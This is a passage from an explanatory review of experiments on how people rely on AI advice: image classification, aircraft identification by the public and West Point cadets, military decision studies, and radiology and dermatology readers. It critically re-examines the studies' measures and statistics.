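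Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons for this success: people are expert at recognising everyday objects, rating their confidence made them reflect, and feedback taught them when to rely on the classifier. They varied none of these factors in the experiment. Feedback alone is probably not enough, because Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers also received it after every trial and still used their aid inefficiently.

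Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers got less encouraging results in a follow-up experiment, reported in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*. They asked 135 people for a first answer, showed them a classifier's advice and asked again. Some people saw the shaded probabilities, and others saw only the top category. Showing the probabilities raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier but lowered them by 23% with the worst. The researchers suspect that the worst classifier, which had no training on noisy images, gave misleading probabilities.

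When the best classifier's probabilities were hidden, people changed their first answers more often and were less accurate. The researchers call this over-reliance, particularly among people who were confident in their first answers. But they counted all changed answers together, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they did not measure over-reliance directly.

### Estimating reliance without a first answer

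In the 2022 experiment, the advice appeared with the photograph, as it does in many real tools, so participants gave no first answer from which to calculate a switching rate. The same research group built a statistical model to estimate what their first answers would have been.

The model estimates each person's ability and each photograph's difficulty from the unaided trials. These estimates give the probability that a given person would have classified a given photograph correctly without advice. In the model, people form a first answer that isn't observed, keep it if it matches the advice, and otherwise switch to the advice with probability α. Fitting the model finds the values of α that best explain the final answers.

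Suppose a classifier gets a set of photographs right. A person would get 60% of them right alone, and gets 80% right after seeing the classifier's suggestions. The extra 20 points must come from the 40% she would have got wrong, so she switched to the classifier's answer on half of those (0.6 + 0.4α = 0.8, so α = 0.5).

The researchers applied the model to 60 people who saw the advice with the photograph. They estimated that these people switched more often when they were likely to be unsure, when the classifier was confident, and when they worked with a more accurate classifier. The pattern was similar among another 75 people, who had given first answers, so the researchers could count their switches directly.

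Final accuracy was similar too. People who saw the advice immediately were right on 57%, 62% and 68% of photographs with the three classifiers, and people who answered first were right on 56%, 61% and 65%. This is some evidence against a large effect of order on accuracy, but each experiment had only 20 to 25 people per classifier, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

The model's estimates assume that people look just as carefully with advice on the screen as without it. They also assume that people's mistakes fall evenly on the 15 wrong categories, although people are surely more likely to mistake a bear for a dog than for an oven. If the classifier also mistakes bears for dogs, the model will count some shared mistakes as switches to wrong advice and overstate over-reliance.

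### When an evaluator can see who relies on the aid

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, gave participants a reason to worry about how their use of the aid would look to an employer, which the earlier experiments had not done. The study used 80 of Steyvers and colleagues' photographs at the two highest levels of noise. Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, and paid them $10 to classify 50 images. One later withdrew their data. Workers gave a first answer, saw VGG-19's answer and, if they differed, had to choose one of the two. They knew that the classifier was right 85% of the time.

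Workers also knew that an evaluator would score them and that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay. A randomly chosen third learned that the evaluator would see only their final accuracy. The others learned that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed their answers to match the AI's. Almog told everyone that the evaluator was instructed to look for the workers likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

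| | Reliance hidden from evaluator | Reliance visible to evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Answers changed, of all trials | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Answers changed, of disagreement trials | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Making workers' reliance visible to the evaluator led them to switch less often and lowered their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, even though the evaluator could also see their accuracy. The workers did not become more selective about when to switch. When Almog took the data from workers whose reliance was hidden and cancelled 14% of their switches at random, the average gain between first and final answers fell from 23.8 to 20.4 points. This is nearly the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

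Both groups would have done better by copying the classifier every time. They already relied on it too little, and visibility made this worse. Still, the workers accepted right suggestions more often than wrong ones. If they and the classifier seldom made the same mistake, the figures for the first group imply that in every 48 disagreements the classifier was right about 34 times, the worker about four times and neither about ten times. To gain 23.8 points from that many switches, workers must have accepted roughly 70 to 80% of right suggestions and between a quarter and a half of wrong ones. By a similar estimate, Hua and colleagues' participants accepted 49% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones when matching faces.

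Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. After the task, Almog let them choose one strength to emphasise in public feedback on their Upwork profile. Of the workers who expected the feedback to reveal how much they had relied on the AI, 26% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 12% of those whose reliance was hidden. Some workers learned that the evaluator had been assured of their good record on the platform, but this did not make them more willing to switch their answers.

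Their fear had some basis. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score other workers' profiles. Part of their pay depended on how accurate a worker they had rated highly turned out to be. On average, accepting three more of the AI's suggestions lowered a profile's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Some of this penalty may be reasonable. If two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably gave better first answers. A score from 50 images is partly luck, so knowing who gave better first answers could help predict future performance.

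The effect also appears without the prospect of a second job. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave a similar 50-image task to 220 people online, with a bonus that depended only on accuracy. Everyone then had to join a short video call to hear whether they had won the bonus, and nearly all joined. Half knew beforehand that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had used the AI and compare it with the average. They used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Embarrassment could explain this, but so could the mention of an average, which may have encouraged people to stay near whatever level of use they thought was normal.

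These experiments suggest that a trial in which no one watches the participants can overstate how readily people would follow the same aid at work. In other settings, such a trial could understate it. Almog cites evidence that algorithmic recommendations may protect judges' reputations when the judges make visible mistakes. People who expect more blame for overruling a machine than for following it may rely on it more when others are watching.

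## Identifying aircraft: the public in nine countries and West Point cadets

Most of the image experiments described so far involved no more than a few hundred people, usually from one country. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones with the help of a simulated aid. They wanted to know how people making national security decisions might treat AI advice, and they registered their predictions in advance.

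In 2025, a team that included both researchers gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public of about the same age. This difference is probably real, but the experiment cannot show that training caused it. The team also found that cadets and the public were equally likely to reject correct advice, but that result seems to come from counting trials where there was nothing to reject.

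### The task

Survey firms recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only people in cities. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

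Participants began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft, and they learned after each round whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. The last five rounds were harder because one of the three features could be completely hidden, so even a careful person could not always work out the answer.

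In each test round, participants gave a first answer and then read a teammate's conclusion. The teammate was described as either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and as either having gone through "extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and kept or changed it. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong half the time regardless of how the teammate was described.

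These combinations make eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

### What a switching rate of 23% means

Participants changed their first answer on 23% of the 80,158 trials with advice. That total includes trials on which the advice agreed with them. The advice was right on a random half of trials, so it contradicted about half of all first answers, or about 40,000, however accurate those answers were. If people changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they switched on about 46% of those trials. Almog's freelancers switched on 64% of disagreements when their reliance was hidden, but the classifier advising them was far more accurate.

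Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the advice. If 46% of participants clicked at random both times and everyone else ignored the advice, the random clickers would change half their answers, and the overall rate would still be 23%. This extreme case cannot fully explain the result, because people switched somewhat more often when the adviser was well tested, but the experiment offers no good way to rule out a milder version. Participants in the control condition could not revise their answers, so that condition does not show how often people change their answers on a second look without advice. Horowitz and Kahn also do not report how often people changed an answer that the advice agreed with, which would give some idea of how common careless clicking was.

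The practice scores are a reason to worry about this. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, or 53%, where guessing would give 50%. The standard deviation was 1.21, only slightly more than the 1.12 expected from guessing. Most people had apparently learned little about telling the aircraft apart, even with unlimited time and a clear view.

When someone changes a correct answer to match wrong advice, the change looks like over-reliance in the data. That is a fair description of a soldier who recognises an aircraft and then defers to a mistaken computer. But someone who guessed "friendly", and knew it was a guess, had no knowledge to give up, so it was reasonable to adopt the answer of a system that had supposedly been tested extensively.

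A switching rate also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Advice that is right half the time makes no difference on average to someone who is guessing, but someone who is right 80% of the time alone would drop to 50% by following all of it. Horowitz and Kahn's main results combine good and bad changes, so they measure how much the advice influenced people (and perhaps how careless some of them were), but not whether people relied on it too much.

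The adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the one described as still in training. Outside an experiment, it makes sense to rely more on a well-tested system, but participants who took the description seriously here gained nothing from it. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to an aid's reputation, but not whether they rely more on aids that are more accurate.

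### Does a little knowledge of AI make people rely on it more?

Horowitz and Kahn's main prediction was that people with no background in AI would be wary of it, those with a little would rely on it too much, and those with a lot would fall somewhere in between. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate how well they understand it.

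Each participant received a background score from 0 to 1. Familiarity (how much someone had heard or read about AI) counted for 40% of the score, experience (programming, and using applications they recognised as AI) for 40%, and a two-question quiz for 20%. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both questions fully right.

Among trials with advice from an AI, a statistical model predicted that people would switch 20% of the time at the lowest level of background, 25% at the peak and 16% at the highest level. The separate components gave similar curves:

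| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The data support the rise better than the fall. The average participant scored 0.23 for background, and only about a quarter scored above 0.31. The model fits a curve with a single bend, and its coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, so well over three quarters of the participants were on the rising side. They give 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, they give about 19%, close to the 20% predicted for someone with no background.

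The raw averages, which do not depend on the shape of this curve, also rose and then fell. They peaked at around the average score, which is about half the score at which the model peaks, and levelled off above 0.31. So people with some background in AI probably switched a little more than those with none. The claim that experts switch less than complete novices is an extrapolation.

Even if the curve were reliable, it would show only how switching varied, and Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation of the peak as automation bias needs evidence about errors. Their appendix has some, based only on changes from wrong to right or right to wrong after advice from an AI. Among people who had scored below 60% in practice, about half of these changes were to the right answer at the lowest levels of AI background, compared with nearly 70% at the highest. If this holds up, knowing more about AI helped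 people choose when to follow it, which is a more interesting finding than the curve. But it again depends on the few people at the top of the scale.

Self-confidence also seems to have mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on more than 25% of trials with AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score to measure self-confidence because participants had just learned how well they were doing. Since the scores were close to what guessing would produce, much of the difference between good and bad scores was luck. People may therefore have resisted advice because they mistook luck in practice for skill.

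### The same test at West Point

The researchers in the cadet study contacted 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups had an average age of about 22, but they differed in several other ways.

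| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year tested | 2022 | 2025 |
| Where | Nine countries | West Point |
| Men | 43% | 72% |
| Science or engineering education | 36% | 59% |
| AI background score | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed, of trials with advice | 23% | 14% |

Cadets saw more benefits in AI than the public did and found it more exciting, but they also worried more about its dangers. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, but among cadets, those who disagreed were the larger group by seven points.

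The researchers measured errors only on AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could in principle check the advice against the aircraft's visible features. They called following wrong advice "automation bias" and rejecting right advice "algorithm aversion". They reported automation bias in 3.9% of trials for cadets and 9.0% for the public, a statistically significant difference. Algorithm aversion was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

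They then ran a regression on the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. It predicted that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3%).

### Which trials the percentages count

The predictions of 8.3% and 18.2% are about twice the 3.9% and 9.0% in the simpler comparison because the denominators differ. The researchers write that they selected trials on which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals of 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for cadets are about twice what that selection should give.

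The 702 members of the public each completed five easy trials, or 3,510 in all. An AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so about 1,560 of these trials should have had AI advice, and the advice should have disagreed with the participant in about half of them, or 780. The same calculation for cadets gives 524 trials with AI advice and 262 disagreements. The reported totals match the counts of all easy trials with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the participant.

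The table below divides the reported counts by half of each total, since the advice was right on about half the trials and wrong on the rest.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials reported | 1,592 | 516 |
| Counted as automation bias | 143 | 20 |
| … of all trials reported | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| … of trials with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 718 | 229 |
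| … of all trials reported | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| … of trials with right advice | about 90% | about 89% |

The figures for automation bias now agree with the regression, but those for aversion are hard to believe. They show cadets rejecting correct advice in 89% of cases. A person can only reject correct advice if their first answer was wrong, so the cadets' first answers must have been wrong at least that often, but in practice they were wrong 23% of the time.

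The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted every unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, even when the advice matched the participant's first answer. If cadets' first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, only about 59 of their 258 trials with correct advice began with a wrong answer. At least 170 of the 229 supposed rejections would then be cases in which a cadet answered "friendly", the AI suggested the same and the cadet kept that answer. By the same reasoning, at least 336 of the public's 718 supposed rejections would be spurious.

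Counted this way, the score barely measures aversion. Someone who ignored all advice would score 50%, because every trial with correct advice would count as a rejection. Someone as accurate as the cadets who accepted every suggestion would still score 38.5%. Two groups that differ greatly in how they treat correct advice can therefore get nearly the same score.

These counts therefore do not support two of the study's conclusions, though either could be true. The first is that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The second is that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice. The researchers do acknowledge a smaller problem with the measure, which is that a person who keeps their answer may be confident in it and not averse to the AI.

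The finding about wrong advice still holds after the recount, and the difference between the groups may be larger than reported. People can be misled only when their first answer is right, which was probably more common among cadets. If each group was as accurate as in the practice rounds, about 414 of the public's trials with wrong advice and 199 of the cadets' began with a right answer. The public would then have abandoned that answer about 35% of the time and cadets about 10%. These estimates are rough because the test rounds had a time limit and hid part of the aircraft, so accuracy may have differed from practice.

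The overall switching rates also differ between the tables and the text. The tables give 23% for the public and 14% for cadets over all trials with advice, while the text gives 11.6% and 6.5%. The text's figures are about half as large, so they may include only some of the switches, perhaps those that followed wrong advice, but the researchers do not say so.

The supplement does not answer either question. It contains the survey questions, example images, correlations between the background measures and a second version of the regression, which gives much the same result. It does not report how often the AI contradicted a first answer, either when the AI was right or when it was wrong. With those two counts and the number of changed answers in each case, a reader could calculate the four outcomes that matter when a person and an aid disagree.

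The design also excludes what automation researchers call omission errors, in which an aid fails to raise an alarm and the person, used to relying on it, does nothing. Here the aid either gave an answer or was unavailable, and when it was unavailable participants could not do anything further. The researchers note that their results concern only errors that people make by following advice.

### Whether training explains the difference

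Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as good news about training. It mentions West Point's 2024–25 academic theme, which concerned humans and machines on the battlefield, and concludes that this and other efforts "seemed to work". It also describes automation bias as trusting a mistaken chatbot, although the experiment had no chatbot, only a sentence attributing an answer to an algorithm.

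The experiment did not vary training. All the cadets came from West Point and none of the public sample were tested there, so any difference between the two groups could explain the result. The researchers say identifying the cause was beyond the scope of their paper, but they suggest that education and exposure to AI can shape how soldiers use it.

Skill is the most obvious alternative explanation. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice and the public 52%, and people who can tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to reject a wrong answer. The difference remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. A person who is guessing gets four or five right about 19% of the time, and one who is right 77% of the time on average gets three or fewer about a third of the time. Adjusting for these scores therefore removes only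 part of any difference in skill, and the rest will look like an effect of being at West Point.

Motivation could produce the same pattern. The cadets had volunteered through their course director for a study about a military task, while the public were answering an online survey. If more of the public than the cadets clicked through without much thought, the public would have done worse during practice and changed more of their answers, as they did. This explanation is hard to dismiss because the public scored near chance.

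The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The researchers argue that the aircraft had not changed, that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much, and that the cadets' training was the most important difference. Yet they also accept that some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background "undoubtedly" reflect greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. If exposure changed the cadets, it may have changed other young people too, so students tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison, preferably American students, since the public sample came from nine countries.

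The study has some evidence against the version of the training explanation in which cadets did better because they knew more about AI. If that were the reason, people with more AI background should have resisted wrong advice better within each group, but AI background made no detectable difference in the regression. The regression assumes a straight-line relationship, however, so it could miss a rise and fall like the one Horowitz and Kahn predicted. Military training could also help in ways unrelated to AI, such as by teaching people to check features methodically under time pressure.

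Testing cadets before and after a course on AI would be more informative, particularly if the academy randomly assigned some of them to take it later. For now, it is safest to conclude only that these cadets were harder to mislead than these young civilians. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but argued that the result suggests such training could work.

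### Can the public stand in for soldiers?

The cadet result casts some doubt on one of the reasons Horowitz and Kahn gave for testing the public in the original study. They saw no reason to expect the public to differ on this task from the people who would do it in practice, who would be fairly junior military personnel. Their other reasons were that research on political attitudes finds the public is often a good guide to what elites think, that AI is too new for officials to have long experience that sets them apart, and that comparing officials across nine countries would have been difficult.

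On the same task, cadets scored 25 percentage points higher than the public during practice and changed their answers far less often. As far as the published description shows, the cadets had not been trained on these aircraft either. If people at the start of a military career differ this much from civilians of the same age, experienced operators could differ more. The public results may still indicate general tendencies, such as whether people rely more on a well-tested adviser, but they are a poor guide to how often soldiers would follow wrong advice.

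The results from cadets don't settle the matter either, because cadets are future officers and, according to Horowitz and Kahn, junior ranks would identify aircraft. The researchers who tested the cadets suggest repeating the test with non-commissioned officers and with mid- or late-career officers.

### Advice from a machine or from a human analyst

The aircraft experiments used identical wording for human and AI advisers, so they can show whether people treat advice differently when it comes from a machine. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, the public as a whole switched most often for the human analyst, but they switched more for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an algorithm in training to be better than an analyst at the same stage. The description itself raised the switching rate by less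 than two percentage points for either kind of adviser.

Among the 702 young people in the comparison group, the difference between AI and human advice was not statistically significant (12.1% and 11.1%), and among cadets it was even smaller (6.5% and 6.1%). These are the lower rates from the text of the cadet study and may leave out some changes. Howard and colleagues had also found that it made no difference whether a computer or a person had supposedly compared two faces.

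Cadets switched on 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The researchers regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is at least a sign that cadets read the description and thought it relevant, but it does not show that their trust was well calibrated, because the well-tested advisers were no more accurate.

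Soldiers may care more about the source when deciding whether to attack. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments using a replica of a real AI system for recommending military targets. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

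Shereshevsky concludes that there was no evidence of automation bias, and objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume it without testing. The assumption does need testing, and this study's military sample was much larger than the cadet study's. But comparing responses to human and AI recommendations measures which source participants preferred. The preference would look the same if they approved far too many strikes from both sources, or far too few. Showing that people relied too much or too little on the AI requires cases in which the recommendation is known to be right or wrong. Approving a strike also involves judging how much harm is acceptable, and there is no set of correct answers to check that judgement against.

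The aircraft task has correct answers, but mistakes have no consequences, which may be one reason the source of the suggestion mattered so little. Another may be that a cadet deciding whether a wing is tapered can look at the wing, while an officer reading an intelligence summary has to take much of it on trust and so has more reason to care who wrote it. This would fit the finding that extra detail removed the gap.

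In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an Australian experiment that used video. They asked 81 trainee officers to imagine operating a remote weapon that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and their answers could be marked right or wrong. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

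The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly, although the trainees had room to improve. In the clearer footage of one set of clips, the published estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera. They usually shot the person holding a camera, and correct labels did not noticeably reduce these mistakes.

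With 81 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. In that set of clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, but the margin of error runs from about a third below the average odds of a correct decision to about a half above them. The trainees also didn't judge each clip before seeing its label, so it is impossible to count how many decisions the labels changed.

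Dobos and colleagues suggest that people may trust their own eyes over a machine's output. They also note that they had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. Every label carried that warning, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

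## Reading medical images: professionals as participants

Most participants in the experiments described so far had learned their task minutes before it began. Radiologists and dermatologists classify images for a living, so following a bad suggestion can make their skilled judgments worse. They also often have information about the patient that the aid lacks. Experiments with these professionals seem to contradict one another. In one large study, radiologists gave an AI's predictions much too little weight, while in others, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced specialists. Differences in design explain much of the apparent contradiction, and the same reader could show both behaviors.

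### Chest X-rays with and without AI and patient history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read past chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital system. The study was first released in 2023 and last revised in August 2026. The aid was CheXpert, a classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which estimates the probability of various conditions from the image alone. A radiologist usually also has the patient's history, such as the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, and without one cancer is more likely.

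The experiment had a two-by-two design. Radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history.

| | No AI predictions | AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **No history** | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| **History** | X-ray and history | X-ray, AI and history |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of the AI, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the history. For each condition, radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and stated whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad conditions, lung opacities and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

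Ideally, the same radiologist would read the same X-ray with and without the AI, but someone who remembers a case is no longer judging it afresh. The researchers handled this by using three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a case twice.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
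- 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then the same 50 with it.

The first design rules out memory of the case but cannot show how anyone's judgement of a particular X-ray changed. The third can, but some of the change might come from reading the case again. The second let the researchers check whether people remembered. Radiologists' answers moved towards a prediction on the screen, but not towards one they had seen for the same case in an earlier session. Average results were similar in all three designs.

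Most participants worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and the researchers paid these companies between $7.50 and $13 per case. A randomly chosen group could also win $120, and reporting their honest estimates gave them the best chance of winning. The bonus made no detectable difference. Participants were also no less accurate than the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, so there is little sign that they treated the task as just an exercise.

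### Choosing the right answer without a definitive test

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors mostly order it for patients they already suspect of having the condition. Medical records therefore could not provide a right answer for every case. Five chest specialists from Mount Sinai in New York read all 324 cases, along with the patients' histories, and the researchers averaged the probabilities they gave for each condition. A condition counted as present if the average was above 50%, so accuracy in this study means agreement with the panel of specialists.

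By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. If one X-ray showed a condition and another did not, the AI gave the first a higher probability 85% of the time. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's would have done so 88% of the time.

The AI's ranking depends heavily on who is on the panel. When the researchers took the right answers from the other participants who had seen the history, the AI was better than only 43% of radiologists, even though the two standards agreed on 89% of answers. It is therefore unclear whether the AI was better than most of the radiologists it advised.

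### What the predictions and the history changed

Without the AI or the history, the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer (1 for present, 0 for absent) was 0.226. The AI's predictions raised this distance by 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%, a small but significant improvement.

Radiologists gave probabilities that were 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see those predictions. Seeing them did not help on average, because losses in some cases offset gains in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when they fell in the middle of the probability range.

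The predictions also seemed to help radiologists who were unsure and to hurt those who were confident that a condition was absent. This evidence is weaker because the researchers grouped cases by the radiologist's own unaided reading. People do not give exactly the same probability every time they read an X-ray. If one reading is close to zero, another reading of the same case will tend to be higher, which makes it less accurate if the condition is absent. Some of the apparent harm could therefore arise even if the AI had no effect. Grouping cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

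The benefit of the history is also less certain than it looks. The panel had read the same notes, so the history may partly have helped radiologists agree with other people who had seen it. When the right answer came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, the history brought no improvement (+0.003). A patient's symptoms probably give radiologists some useful information, but showing that they make diagnoses more accurate requires a standard that does not depend on radiologists' opinions.

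### How an ideal reader would use a prediction

To find out why accurate predictions did not help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines both sources of evidence correctly. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent.

Suppose 15% of X-rays show a certain condition, and a radiologist who has studied the image and the notes puts its probability at 20%. The radiologist's odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The AI's prediction is 40%. Although this is below 50%, it is evidence for the condition because it is well above 15%. The strength of this evidence is the odds at 40% divided by the odds at 15%, which is 0.67 ÷ 0.18, or about 3.8. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the ideal reader multiplies 0.25 by 3.8 and gets odds of 0.94, or a probability of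 49%.

Suppose the AI's 40% is based entirely on a cloudy patch that the radiologist has also seen, and 40% of all X-rays with such a patch show the condition. The radiologist has already taken the patch into account and settled on 20% because of something in the notes. The prediction then adds nothing, and the right answer is still 20%. A radiologist who multiplied the odds by 3.8 anyway would count the patch twice and arrive at 49%.

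The researchers call this error signal dependence neglect. Their model allows for it and also lets people give each source too much or too little weight:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

For an ideal radiologist, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the strength of the AI's evidence excludes anything the radiologist has already taken into account. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. If *b* is larger, the radiologist gives the AI too much relative weight, which the researchers call automation bias.

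In the best-fitting version, *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88, and radiologists treat the AI's evidence as if it were independent of their own. A revision that Agarwal and colleagues released in November 2025 used a different statistical method and produced almost the same weights. In the example of the cloudy patch, a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and full weight on the radiologist's own gives a probability of 26%. The low weight makes the error smaller, but the radiologist still moves away from the right answer.

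Double counting can explain why some predictions did harm, but underweighting alone cannot. A person whose only error was underweighting would move in the right direction but not far enough, and would still do at least as well as without the AI. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, however, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, whereas the ideal reader would have lowered them.

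Underweighting is the less certain of the two errors. Even without the AI, radiologists tended to overstate the risk. Their probabilities averaged 23%, while the panel found the conditions in about 15% of cases. When the researchers rescaled each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the panel found the condition, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own judgement, so radiologists seem to have underweighted both almost equally. The version with double counting still fitted best, although every version fitted much worse than before the rescaling.

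Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how a hospital should divide cases between radiologists and the AI, given these errors. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions, and few to a radiologist who sees them. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists who see the predictions. They assumed in these calculations that the panel was correct, so a different panel might lead to a different division.

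### Deliberately wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown a category supposedly chosen by an AI, but the study did not use a working classifier. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the aid. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

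| Radiologists' experience | Right answers with a right suggestion | Right answers with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are among the largest in any aided recognition experiment. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read than the other 28, that could explain part of the differences, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%. Unaided readings of the same mammograms would have shown how much difficulty contributed.

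Even in this study, radiologists sometimes rejected correct suggestions. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would make about ten errors on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions and about six on the 28 with correct ones, or about 16 in total. Copying the aid every time would produce 12. If the aid were wrong on only two of the 40 mammograms and the rates stayed the same, the radiologist would make about eight errors by rejecting correct suggestions and fewer than two by following wrong ones. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, partly because the aid was simulated.

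### Skin images and a first answer

In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 online participants to sort magnified images of pigmented skin into seven diagnoses. The participants included 169 certified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. For every image, they gave a first answer, saw one of four kinds of support and answered again.

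Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when people saw an AI's probability for each diagnosis. It also rose when they saw how often other human raters had chosen each diagnosis. It did not rise when the AI retrieved similar images with known diagnoses, or when people saw only the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant, which is little help in choosing among seven diagnoses.

Participants aided by the AI were about as accurate as the AI alone, which averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, each equally common in the test. The results for individual doctors therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that good AI support makes doctors more accurate than either doctors or AI alone. Combining the AI's probabilities with the answers of a group of people did outperform both, with 81.0% correct compared with 76.9% for the AI and 73.7% for the group.

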